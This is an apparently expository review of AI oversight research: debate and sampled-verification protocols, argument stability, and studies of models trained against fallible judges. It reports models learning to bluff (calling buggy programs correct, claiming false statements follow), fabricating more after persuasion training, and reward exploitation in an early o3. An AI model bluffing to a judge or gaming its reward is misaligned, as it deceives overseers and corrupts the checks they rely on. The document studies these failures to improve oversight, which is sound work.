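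In the example with 100 steps, the estimator can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each step then has a 99% chance of being true, but the whole argument has no chance of being valid. Suppose the prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, as it is 99 times out of 100, the prover gains 0.01. If it is false, the prover loses 0.99. The average gain is

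0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

If neither the prover nor the estimator can locate an error, the prover can't benefit from it, and the estimator doesn't have to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which an honest estimator can match any dishonest prover on average without much more computing power than the prover has.

This protection can also work against an honest prover. If all 100 steps are true, the estimator can still give each a 99% chance of being true and treat the whole argument as invalid. Each probability is off by only 0.01, so the prover has little to gain from objecting. The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion.

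An argument is stable if, whenever each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies find it effective, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

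Mathematical proofs are therefore a hard case for this method, since one false step can invalidate the whole argument. A scientific or legal conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence may suit it better. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is safe but unhelpful. In the theorem, each additional claim considered at once also multiplies the estimator's work by about eight.

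These theorems are about idealized players. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.

### When nobody can describe how to do the task

Chen and colleagues do not use a second debater. In their setting, a person could in principle reach the answer by making many small judgments and combining them according to known rules, but this would take too long. Their example is checking every passage of a long legal contract. The AI system does this work instead and commits to all its judgments using a cryptographic code that prevents it from changing them later. The person then checks a random sample.

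One protocol needs only 40 random checks if the conclusion would still hold with up to 5% of the judgments wrong. To prove a false conclusion, the AI system would have to get more than 5% of the judgments wrong, and 40 checks would miss all of those errors less than 13% of the time. Repeating the procedure lowers the risk further.

The person must still know the rules for combining the judgments. Chen and colleagues leave open the case in which the overseer has no description of the computation, as when people want an AI system to do something they can't do themselves. Much open-ended research fits this case, as do forecasts that depend on experience. These theories also use human judgment to define the right answer to each small question, which assumes away disputes over values.

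Experts often know more than they can justify step by step. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can reasonably be 90% confident of far more things than they could prove to a layperson with the same confidence. Recchia and colleagues describe how this could distort debate. A model may predict the next word of a document very well from patterns it can't explain. If another word is easier to defend, debate could reward the model for choosing that word over the more likely one.

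Science deals with this partly by testing theories as well as arguing for them. People can trust a theory because its predictions come true or because a device based on it works, even if few of them can follow the reasoning. Peer review is closer to training a model against a judge, and in some fields researchers have learned to produce publishable results that other laboratories can't reproduce. Markets let people profit from being right before everyone agrees with them, but markets also depend on an outcome that eventually becomes known.

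Developers could likewise train models on forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known. A judge's taste couldn't distort the reward, though it may come months or years after the forecast. This would help less with policy advice, because nobody sees what would have happened under a policy that a government rejected. Training on outcomes also rewards a model for finding the truth, but not necessarily for reporting it. Mathematics and philosophy make progress with few or no experiments, so outcomes can't be the only way to correct errors.

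### From proofs to judges' errors in general

The conclusion that training can exploit a judge's errors carries over best. The calculation of how selection affects precision uses only the judge's acceptance rates and the share of outputs that are correct, so it applies equally to medical answers or summaries. The studies of programs, reading questions and medical rubrics also found judges giving credit to work that did not deserve it.

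Bottman and Oblomkov provide a more exact test, because they applied one rule to three kinds of task. In their programming task, the model says whether a program is correct. Answering "correct" always earns b, even if the program has a bug, because the reward has no way to confirm that answer. Answering "buggy" earns r only if the model also supplies an input that makes the program fail. If the model manages this with probability p, honesty about a buggy program pays better when

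p × r > b.

If the model's failing inputs work 70% of the time and answering "correct" earns 1 point, a working input has to earn more than about 1.43 points for trying to find one to have the higher expected reward. The same comparison applied to a logic task and to a test in which a model could decline to answer grade-school mathematics problems. Across seven combinations of model and task, the honest behaviour never collapsed by the end of a run above the threshold, but it did in most runs well below it. Some runs just below the threshold recovered because training raised the model's success rate before it had stopped trying.

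The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and Bottman and Oblomkov did not test open-ended tasks. But one rule worked on three tasks, which suggests that the incentive to bluff depends more on what the reward can check than on the subject.

The error rates don't carry over. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve two-thirds of the problems alone, and few judges of policy advice will have a comparable advantage. This suggests that error rates for proofs understate the problem in other domains. But where a conclusion rests on many independent pieces of evidence, a judge who misses one error may still reach the right verdict.

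### From proofs to remedies in general

Each remedy relies on particular features of proofs, so some should carry over much better than others. Formal checking needs a formal statement, so it can't be used on most advice or summaries. Retraining a judge on bluffs requires someone to label them correctly. A critic needs an error it can point to and a judge who can confirm it.

By that standard, critics should help with summaries, at least when the error is an unsupported sentence. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they also saw critiques written by a model. But in that study, no model was being trained to pass their review.

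The evidence from debates in other domains is mixed. Kenton and colleagues review experiments in which judges answered questions about long stories. Early debates between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Later debates between skilled people did, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. Results with language models have been better when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and less consistent otherwise. A judge who hears only one side can do worse. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a fact-checking study in which a model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

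Kenton and colleagues say the most critical question their study leaves open is whether debate's benefits transfer to tasks without verifiable answers. Even in mathematics, they needed strict word limits to keep the critic from exploiting the judge. A critic of policy advice could also appeal to the judge's values, and the judge could not dismiss that appeal by checking a calculation.

Increasing the reward for honest answers can also make a model too doubtful, as Bottman and Oblomkov found with two programming models. When they set p × r to three times b, the models became very good at reporting bugs, but the share of correct programs that they called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. The researchers could measure this because they knew which programs were correct. A developer who rewarded a model for admitting doubts about its policy advice would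 have no equally clear way to tell that it had become too doubtful.

### From bluffing in proofs to honesty elsewhere

A model that bluffs in proofs might also be dishonest about other things, or it might have learned a habit that appears only when it writes proofs. Training adjusts the same parameters for every task, so a habit learned in proofs could plausibly spread to other tasks. Bottman and Oblomkov observed a habit spreading within a single task. When they trained a model only on buggy programs, it was calling every correct program buggy by step 30.

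They also tested whether their bluffing models still carried information about which statements were true. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity on logic problems to detect which statements followed from the given rules. After training, ten models claimed that nearly every statement followed, but the classifier still scored statements that did follow above those that didn't at least 92% of the time.

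Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models still represented the truth but had stopped reporting it. However, the scores for false cases had also shifted, so the classifier labelled most of them true at its original cutoff. Training may have changed part of the models' assessment as well as their answers. In the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues, training a prosecutor to persuade clearly damaged its ability to recognize its own fabrications.

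That courtroom experiment is also some of the best evidence that dishonesty learned from a judge can spread to other tasks, since the models later fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice. But these tasks all involve persuading somebody, so they are more alike than a proof and a conversation about a user's health.

Studies disagree on whether models that learn to cheat on programming tasks also misbehave more broadly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to exploit its reward, and a copy of GPT-4o trained on examples of such behaviour. Both scored 0% on the paper's main test of broader misbehaviour. Other tests showed some effects, and an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona became more active in GPT-4o. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues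 that did find broader misbehaviour after a model learned to exploit its reward.

Other evidence suggests that exploiting a reward and deceiving people are partly separate inside a model. Bottman and Oblomkov describe work by Taufeeque and colleagues, who used classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect programs that cheated their tests. A classifier built for this task could distinguish those programs from legitimate ones, but general deception classifiers did much worse.

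The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in an early version of o3 extended beyond one kind of test, affecting both promises and reports. But because the training was for general capabilities, the study can't show whether proofs contributed to this behavior.

The most direct experiment would train a model on proofs against a fallible judge and then measure its honesty on unrelated tasks. It isn't clear that anyone has published such an experiment. Kenton and colleagues leave the connection between debate training and deception to future work, and Bottman and Oblomkov did not test their models on unrelated tasks.

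Such an experiment would need several copies of one model, trained on the same problems. One copy could earn reward for acceptance by the judge, another for correct answers, and a third partly for admitting gaps, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did. Researchers could then ask each copy questions it can't answer, or press it to contradict its earlier statements, and compare the results with those from before training. Without the copy trained on correct answers, they couldn't tell whether a change came from the judge's errors or from more training on mathematics.
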